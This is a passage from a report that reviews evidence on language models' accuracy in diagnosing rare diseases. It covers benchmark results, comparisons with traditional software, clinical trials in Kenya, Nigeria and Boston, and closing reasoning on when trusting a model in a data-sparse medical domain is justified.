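Accuracy tended to be lower on benchmarks with a larger share of ultra-rare diseases. But RareBench and MAC Medline have nearly the same share, and the best scores on RareBench are more than twice those on MAC Medline. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with several cases of each disease are easier, though the Phenopacket Store has the most cases per disease and low scores. The team also chose this comparison after seeing the results, and could find prevalence figures for only about half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store.

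How a case is presented may affect a model's accuracy as much as which disease the patient has. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to diagnose rare diseases. When RaDaR was given full notes from patients at three Chinese hospitals, its five suggestions included the right disease in 67%, 73% and 84% of cases. With only lists of symptoms taken from the same notes, the figures were 35%, 29% and 56%. Across the studies that Nguyen and colleagues combined, the gap between clinical text and symptom lists was much smaller, 47.3% against 39.6%, and could have been due to chance.

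GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy varied widely with the test used. Its first diagnosis was right in 19.9% of 4,917 cases from the Phenopacket Store. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported 90.1% on 121 diseases from China's official rare disease list, counting an answer as right if any of six suggested diagnoses was correct. The first suggestion alone was right for 94 of the 121 diseases (78%). The remaining gap is probably mainly because Zhong and colleagues gave the model a description of each disease's typical features, while the Phenopacket Store describes individual patients, who rarely have every feature of a disease and may have unrelated ones.

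Newer models have also scored well. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ranked the correct disease first for 36 of 40 diseases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 27. *RareLens* (2026), a much larger test of 8,567 cases, found that GPT-5's top-ranked diagnosis was right in 57.1% of cases at the first visit and 81.0% once follow-up information was available. A specialised system, RareDiagnosis, reached 65.5% and 88.4%. Stronger general models have since replaced all of these. Because each study used different cases, it is unclear from the scores how much of the rise since GPT-4o comes from better models.

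ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital used a new model to review the genetic data of 18 patients who had gone undiagnosed for years. One had a muscle disease with only about 60 published cases. Specialists made the final diagnoses, and a laboratory confirmed them. Eighteen patients are too few to establish how often the method works, but they are evidence that a model can suggest a correct diagnosis despite very sparse literature when it also has the patient's genetic data.

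Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 older studies as having a high risk of bias, 18 of them because the test cases might have been in the training data. None of the studies followed new patients to see whether a system helped to diagnose them.

### Traditional software and the models' own knowledge

Doctors had diagnostic software for rare diseases long before language models. Exomiser, which many genetics laboratories use, compares a patient's symptoms with disease profiles compiled by experts. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) gave Exomiser and seven language models the same 5,213 cases from the Phenopacket Store, covering 378 genetic diseases. Exomiser normally uses genetic data as well, but in this test it had only the symptoms.

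| System | Right disease first | In the first three | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser 14.0.1 | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, July 2024 | 19% | 28% | 31% |

The other general models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between o1-preview and Meditron3-70B, the best of three medical models. Another medical model, MedFound-176B, almost never found the right disease.

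Exomiser has an advantage on rare diseases because it doesn't learn from repetition. It can use an expert's profile of a disease however rarely other sources mention the disease. The test may also have favoured Exomiser for two reasons. Exomiser was designed for standard symptom terms, whereas language models can also use details in a doctor's notes that those terms leave out. Several of the researchers helped to develop Exomiser.

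Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR overtook the traditional tools on the same cases, with the right disease in its first five suggestions 48.2% of the time. Reese and colleagues found that Exomiser had the right disease in its first three suggestions 46.3% of the time and in its first ten 58.5% of the time, so its score for the first five must lie between the two. RaDaR's lead over Exomiser would therefore be at most two percentage points, and Exomiser could be ahead.

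#### What the models know about each disease

A wrong diagnosis doesn't show whether a model lacked knowledge of the disease or failed to use it. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge directly by giving six models the names of 10,892 diseases from Orphanet and asking for each disease's main symptoms and the genes that cause it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Phi-4 and the small Llama 3.2 3B.

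The models did much better on genes than on symptoms. Claude named a median of 64% of the known genes, GPT-4o named 61%, and the other models named between 35% and 50%. The score for symptoms was the number of terms that appeared on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number of distinct terms across the two lists. For example, if a model names ten symptoms, the experts name 15 and three are the same, the score is 3/22, or 0.14. The median score was below 0.10 for all six models.

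Part of this gap arises because a gene has one standard symbol, such as SLC34A2, while people describe a symptom in many ways, and the strict measure gives no credit for a closely related term. On a more lenient scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity was about 0.55 for Claude and GPT-4o and 0.40 for the other models.

The overlap had no meaningful correlation with how many people had a disease. Groza and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't simply reflect how often a disease appears on the web. But the number of patients is a poor measure of the amount of text. Microlithiasis, for example, has more than one paper for every two recorded patients, a ratio that a disease as common as COPD could never reach. The result is good evidence that prevalence doesn't directly cause errors, but it leaves open whether text frequency does. Kandpal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues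 measured text frequency by counting documents and scholarly works.

A language model that can list the symptoms of a named disease may not be able to work back from a patient's symptoms to the name. LIRICAL, another traditional diagnostic program, normally relies on lists of symptoms written by experts. When Groza and colleagues replaced those lists with Claude's, the program found the right disease about as often as it did with Orphanet's lists. When they asked the models to diagnose the same patients directly, the right disease was among the first ten suggestions in seldom more than 10% of cases. That rate is far below what Reese and colleagues found on similar cases, so the exact figure probably depends on how each group matched disease names.

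### What fine-tuning and retrieval add

Fine-tuning can teach a model to diagnose particular rare diseases, but the benefit may not extend to others. *Multimodal integrated knowledge transfer to large language models through preference optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MINT, which the researchers applied to Llama 3.2 3B. A separate program, trained on patients' faces and symptoms, ranked the possible diseases for each of 6,522 patients. The researchers trained Llama to prefer the ten most likely diseases to the ten least likely.

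They tested the result on 5,980 artificial clinical notes based on published cases. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right for 72 diseases in the training set and 396 outside it.

| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Diseases in the training set | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| With retrieval | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 14.7% | 8.5% |
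| With MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |

The original model did better on the second group of diseases, so that group wasn't harder to begin with, but both kinds of fine-tuning made the model worse on it. Of the 396 diseases, 377 never appeared among the preferred or rejected answers, and training pushed the model towards the diseases that did appear.

Whether a hospital should choose MINT or retrieval depends on the share *s* of its patients whose diseases are in the training set. MINT's expected accuracy is 47.6*s* + 7.0(1 − *s*), and retrieval's is 26.5*s* + 13.8(1 − *s*). The two are equal when *s* is about 24%. Below that, retrieval is more accurate, but a developer who tested only on diseases from the training set would not see this.

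A larger system showed a similar drop. Nguyen and colleagues report that RareSeek, a fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters, was right in 68.4% of cases from the institution whose records it was trained on and 39.2% of RareBench cases. Some of the difference may arise because RareBench describes patients in a different form.

Retrieval has produced some of the largest gains on ultra-rare diseases. On the Phenopacket Store, most models scored between 19% and 24% without retrieval, while RareSeek reached 41.4% when it could look up links between diseases and symptoms in expert databases. DeepRare, an agent that searches for evidence and tests several possible diagnoses, was right in about 57% of 5,426 cases, compared with 26% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. In all four papers that compared a system with and without such additions on the same benchmark, the additions raised scores by 4.5 to 36 percentage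 points.

In another test of retrieval, Zhong and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, from 47.9% to 79.3% by letting it search ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same 121 disease descriptions it was tested on. The small model was therefore mostly looking up a stronger model's answers. This is evidence that it can find and follow a relevant document, but not that it could diagnose a disease from ordinary medical literature.

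Retrieval also depends on what experts have recorded. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* describes the databases behind such systems as incomplete and biased towards well-studied conditions. According to Groza and colleagues, for example, Orphanet lists symptoms for only 4,281 of its 10,892 diseases, though another collection does so for nearly all of its 8,669.

Developers can partly fill such gaps with artificial cases. Chen and colleagues trained RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 that language models wrote from lists of symptoms. When models had to suggest diagnoses from early, vague signs, RaDaR beat the next-best open model by about one percentage point for diseases affecting one to five people in 10,000, and by nearly seven points for diseases affecting about one in a million. The larger lead on rarer diseases is consistent with artificial cases helping most where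 real ones are scarcest, although RaDaR's other training could also have contributed.

### When rare diseases are easier than common ones

Models don't always do worse on rare diseases. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on RadM-Bench, their collection of 720 radiology cases. Half were English teaching cases from the public website Eurorad, and half were routine cases from a Chinese hospital's private records. The models were GPT-4o, o3, two versions of Gemini and six open models. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

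Each model gave five ranked diagnoses. A complete diagnosis in first place earned 3 points, the same diagnosis in second place earned 2.4, and a very general one in first place earned 1. Every model averaged less than 1.5 points on each half of the benchmark.

Given only the patient's history, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases. In the hospital cases, seven of the ten did worse on rare diseases. Adding images that a radiologist had selected changed the pattern again, for example in the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking.

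| Cases and information | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases, history only | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Teaching cases, with images | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Hospital cases, history only | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Hospital cases, with images | 0.76 | 1.20 |

With images, all ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases. In the hospital cases, five models did so, while the other five, including all four Chinese open models, still did better on common diseases.

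Prevalence alone can't explain these results. If it did, rare diseases should have been harder for models in both collections.

How often a disease appears in text explains more. Medical teachers like to write about striking rare diseases, so those diseases may get more text than their few patients would suggest. The two halves of the benchmark also used different official lists of rare diseases, one American and one Chinese, and the diseases on the Chinese list may appear less often in English text. But Gemini scored low on rare hospital cases from the patient history alone and high once images were added. Its training data must have covered many of those diseases well enough for it to name them with the images, so gaps in that data can't fully explain the low score.

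Contamination could have raised the scores on the teaching cases, some of which date from 1999. Wu and colleagues did not test whether any model had memorised the cases. When given images, o3 averaged 1.14 on the teaching cases but 0.79 on the hospital cases, possibly because it had seen some of the teaching cases in training. However, InternVL3-78B, a Chinese open model, did better on the hospital cases, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.48 on the teaching cases. Contamination from Eurorad also can't explain why o3, when given images, scored 1.15 on rare diseases and 0.76 on common ones in the private hospital records.

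Some rare diseases may also look more distinctive. Editors choose clear examples as teaching cases, and a classic image of a rare disease may be easier to recognise than an unclear image of a common one. A routine history may contain few distinctive clues until someone looks at the scan. This explanation fits the change in Gemini's scores better than the others do, but only 31 of the 360 hospital cases involved rare diseases, so a few unusual patients could have shaped the result.

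In practice, a model may also have to find the important image. When Wu and colleagues replaced the selected images with full scans at ten frames per second, all eight models that could process the scans scored lower, by 5% to 31%. A benchmark built from selected images therefore doesn't test this part of a radiologist's work, which these models did badly.

### Languages and patients with few records

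To test whether the lower scores were partly due to the hospital histories being in Chinese, Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to translate all 360 into English and tested the models again. All ten models scored lower on the translations, nine of them by more than chance would explain, and o3's average fell from 0.59 to 0.40. Chinese was evidently not the main obstacle, but the translations may have lost medical details, which could have masked a benefit from using English.

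Zhong and colleagues translated their 121 disease descriptions from Chinese into English, and bilingual researchers checked the translations. They found a clear disadvantage for some models. The table shows how often the right disease was among each model's six suggestions.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.9% | 51.2% |
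| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.5% | 82.6% |

The small Llama model, from the American company Meta, beat the small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 20 percentage points in English and lost to it by 20 points in Chinese. An English test would have led a Chinese clinic to choose the wrong model. The larger Llama model's scores differed much less between the two languages, and Qwen's were about the same in both.

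The two studies differ on whether translation into English helps. Zhong and colleagues translated tidy descriptions of diseases and had people check the translations, while Wu and colleagues used unchecked machine translations of real hospital histories, which are more likely to contain abbreviations and local expressions. A clinic that plans to translate its notes before giving them to a model would need to test the translation and the model together.

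Equal scores across languages can also mean that a model does equally badly in all of them. One of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues combined is a 2025 paper by Chimirri and colleagues. Its title reports "consistent performance" in ten languages, but GPT-4o's score of 19.9% on the Phenopacket Store comes from the same paper.

Results in Chinese are a poor guide to how models perform in languages with little written text, because developers in China train models on large Chinese collections and nothing comparable exists for Amharic. The small Llama model's result suggests that a model trained mainly on English could lose even more accuracy in a language like Amharic, but this is an inference from Chinese, which has much more text available. Wu and colleagues also warn against applying their results to Spanish, Arabic or Hindi.

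Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients, even when a model uses the same language and looks for the same kinds of disease. RaDaR included the right disease among its five suggestions for at least 67% of patients at each of the three Chinese hospitals, but for only 48% at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore. That hospital's patients differ in age and sex from those of a general hospital, and its records and mix of diseases may differ too, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap. If the Singapore hospital had relied on the Chinese results, it would have overestimated RaDaR's accuracy for its own patients by at least 19 percentage points.

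Some groups hardly appear in the test cases. In the comparison of COPD with relapsing polychondritis by Wang, Yang and Guo, the COPD patients had an average age of 69, and only four of the 28 were women. The high scores on COPD are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would diagnose a younger woman whose lungs have been damaged by smoke from a cooking fire. A model whose true accuracy for women was only 47% would still diagnose all four correctly about one time in 20, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. By the same standard, a model would have to diagnose 14 out of 14 women correctly to rule out an accuracy below 80%.

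## Medical evidence: from test questions to patients

The studies of rare diseases tested models almost entirely on written cases. A hospital also needs to know how well a system will perform on its own patients, and that performance can differ greatly from the developer's results, as it did with an earlier kind of software.

### A warning from sepsis software

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic records. It is not a language model, and its first version was a formula with fixed weights.

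External validation means testing a finished system on data from places or periods not used to build it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model this way on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing and substantially worse than Epic had reported.

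Epic and the researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently, as a member of the research team explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The two sets of results differed because each side counted different groups of people as having sepsis, not because Epic had made an arithmetical mistake.

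The sepsis model's performance at one hospital was also a poor guide to its performance at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital trains it on local data, and it uses an international definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Results still varied widely between institutions, and many alerts were false.

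A model with a good AUC can still produce many false alerts, because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 70 of 1,000 hospital stays involve sepsis, and an alert goes off in 80% of those stays and 15% of the others. That makes 56 correct alerts and about 140 false ones, so roughly seven alerts in ten are false.

### Examination questions

Language models now answer nearly all questions on doctors' licensing examinations correctly. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports results on 793 questions from Japan's national examinations of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok 4 95.6%. The differences between them could be due to chance, and the 2019 questions may have been in the training data. Newer versions of all four models have since come out.

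Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether scores like these depend on familiar patterns. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 in which the new option was correct.

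| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two trained to reason before answering, lost the least.

Bedi and colleagues take the falls in scores as a sign that the models partly matched patterns instead of reasoning. But the altered questions are also harder. Instead of just finding the best option, a model has to reject every option except "None of the other answers", including any that a doctor might defend as second best. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen. The sample is also small (the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall runs from 3 to 19 points), and all six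 models are now old.

### Written cases and the harm in leaving things out

Exam questions list possible answers, but doctors have to decide what to do without such a list. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, notes that leading models can match or beat clinicians on some tasks in diagnosis and treatment. Most of that evidence comes from simulated cases, which cannot establish that a model is safe or effective with patients.

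Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) argue in *First, do NOHARM* that most automated tests measure knowledge and diagnosis but ignore the harm that bad advice could do. They count OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark among the few exceptions. They also cite HealthBench Professional, which uses real chats with clinicians, to support the view that models have improved less consistently at managing complex cases than at answering knowledge questions.

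Their own benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases in ten specialties. Each began as a question that a primary care doctor at Stanford Health Care sent to a specialist in 2023 or 2024, and the researchers changed details to protect the patient. They graded the answers in three steps:

1. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across the 100 cases, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit.
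2. Three doctors, from a panel of 29, rated each action from 1 to 9. An average doctor should recommend actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less. The potential harm of getting an action wrong counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.
3. A language model compared each answer with the list. On a sample of 1,410 judgments, it agreed with doctors about as closely as they agreed with one another.

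In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to the drug nivolumab, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her cancer doctor and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to prevent another reaction.

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature before they answer. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, in which the answer left out something the patient needed. Omissions are hard to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete. The researchers calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice.

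The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates and, as a group, outscored the best general models. Whether clinical tools are better than general models is not settled, since the researchers also cite a 2026 paper by Vishwanath and colleagues whose title reports the opposite result on medical benchmarks.

Each case also had ten variants, with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on these variants, though the drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general models.

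Contamination probably doesn't explain the good scores. The researchers published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. They deliberately trained one model on the published cases and gave another the answers in its input. Both became nearly perfect on the published cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems being evaluated showed such a gap.

The error rates aren't estimates of how often real patients would be harmed. The grading program often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without advice. The cases were all ones that had led a doctor to consult a specialist, so we can infer little from them about simpler problems or emergencies. Most of the testing took place in May and June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

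#### Doctors with a model beside them

The NOHARM team also ran a randomised study with 101 US doctors in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. Doctors scored higher when AI was available, but still below the leading models working alone.

Doctors who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out its appropriate advice. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's. The doctors and the model therefore made partly different mistakes. Every score was based on the same list of actions, so the study measured how complete the plans were, not what happened to patients.

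### When members of the public ask

A doctor can at least recognise which facts a model needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine facing a medical problem at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

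The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the best action when alone |
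|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which would mean about 47% of its answers if the rate for model users were one third. Model users chose the best action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

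Participants often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A model that named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario did so only about 69% of the time in conversation.

Participants then did little better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct.

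The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in Britain an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of the questions for a scenario correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users' answers to that scenario were right. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the scores were higher and only weakly related to those of the real participants.

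All three models are now old, and a newer one might generate better questions for users. The participants also read about an illness instead of having one. A sick person knows more about their own symptoms than a short text can convey, but may also be frightened or in pain.

### Second opinions for health workers in Nigeria and Kenya

Several studies have tested models in working clinics, where health workers use them while seeing patients. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied about 40,000 visits. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

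Those doctors judged the written records without seeing the patients. A model might improve the records more than the care. For example, it might prompt a clinician to write a plan that fits the recorded symptoms when the clinician has missed another symptom.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate the two. It covered 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the doctor judged both of the health worker's plans without being told which was the revised one.

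Using the tool, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Other doctors, from a university and a teaching hospital, read the records of 59 patients and also preferred the revised plans. The researchers had chosen these 59 mainly because the clinic doctors had seen serious problems in the first plan or a large difference between the two plans.

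| Who judged the plans | Patients | First plans with an error | Change after the model's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who read the records | 59 | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Clinic doctors, same patients | 59 | 93% | 4 points lower, possibly chance |
| Clinic doctors, larger sample | 450 | 64% | 1 point lower, possibly chance |

Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The doctors who read the records had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The clinic doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work for them. The study can't show which group was right, but someone who saw only the first row of the table would be much more optimistic about the tool.

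Laboratory tests provided an objective check. After the feedback, health workers ordered 31 fewer malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. They also ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive. The feedback did not significantly improve how well treatments matched test results for these three conditions.

The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Missing information was part of the problem, as it was for the public in Britain. When the researchers gave the model the clinic doctor's description of the patient, its advice on tests improved, but more than one of its recommendations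 per patient still moved the plan away from the doctor's.

#### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

No patient in the Nigerian study received treatment based on the model's advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes when clinicians could use a model's advice during care. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

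The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which can happen when the two groups are split unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is quite possible.

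Other results favoured the tool. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes better when officers had the tool. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, too few to compare the groups on rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

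Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. As with the American doctors, some of the potential benefit was lost because clinicians did not make full use of the model's advice.

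An average over thousands of patients can also hide a large benefit to a few. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinician at a Penda clinic, found a child's heart condition with the tool's help. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. We can't tell from one case how often the tool helps, but the trial was too small to rule out rare successes like this one.

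The trial covered only one private company's urban clinics, which already audited their clinicians and gave them regular feedback. A rural public clinic might gain more from the tool because its care has more room to improve, or less because its patients and records differ more from the model's training data. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

### A chatbot that interviews patients before the doctor does

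Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) asks patients about their symptoms in a text chat, suggests possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor, and writes a summary for the doctor. In earlier tests with actors playing patients, it diagnosed better than primary care doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at one primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025.

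One hundred patients completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. The researchers did not give either model any extra medical training.

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors used the patient's records to decide on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), among its first three suggestions for 73, and somewhere on its list for 88 (90%). Accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. For the other 52, the final diagnosis depended on a clinician's judgment, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions beforehand, which could have made their diagnoses match AMIE's more often.

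Doctors who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. But the clinicians had the advantage of examining patients, seeing their records and reading AMIE's summaries, so the comparison doesn't show how the two would do with equal information.

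Patients viewed AI more favourably after the chat, and still did after the appointment. Clinicians who had read the summaries found them helpful in 75% of cases, and in 57% of cases they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. However, fewer than half of patients felt that the system would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. These ratings were worse than in the tests with actors.

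A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but no chat had to be stopped. This is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, because even if 3% of chats were dangerous enough to stop, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 100 chats. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health problems and people whose main language wasn't English. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether AMIE improved anyone's health.

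The researchers also examined the probabilities that AMIE assigned to its diagnoses during each chat. Its confidence rose as the chat went on, by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong. A doctor reading the summary could not have used that confidence to find the ten patients whose diagnosis AMIE had missed.

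## What evidence would justify trusting a model in a new domain

A hospital that reads about AMIE's results in Boston still has to decide whether to rely on such a system for its own patients. Trust in a model is warranted when people rely on it for a stated use and have good evidence of how it performs in that use. Suppose two clinics use the same model to suggest diagnoses for patients with unexplained lung disease, and both get good results. The first clinic tested the model on its own patients' records beforehand, while the second just liked how it wrote. Only the first clinic's trust was warranted, because the second had no good evidence that the model would perform well.

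The evidence has to be about a specific use, because a model can be trustworthy for one job and not another. A specialist who wants a list of diseases to consider can tolerate several wrong suggestions, but someone deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance can't tolerate a single wrong answer.

### The argument against trust where data are sparse

A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. A test score supports reliance only on cases like those in the test.
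2. A sparse domain supplies few such cases.
3. Users can't inspect the training data to see how closely a new case resembles them.
4. Trust in a model in a sparse domain is therefore unsupported.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if there are no grounds for trust other than test scores and training data. Someone who can check each answer may not need either. The premises can also be disputed.

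Test scores sometimes carry over to new kinds of cases, as they did for many of the image models that Miller and colleagues tested. But a score is weaker evidence the more the new cases differ from the tested ones, and finding out how much weaker requires some graded answers from the new domain.

People already accept doctors on this kind of evidence. Most lung specialists will never see a case of microlithiasis, yet they are allowed to treat it. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, made a similar comparison in a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency reasons that clinicians qualify without facing every situation they may meet, and that nobody could test a device with open-ended inputs on every situation either.

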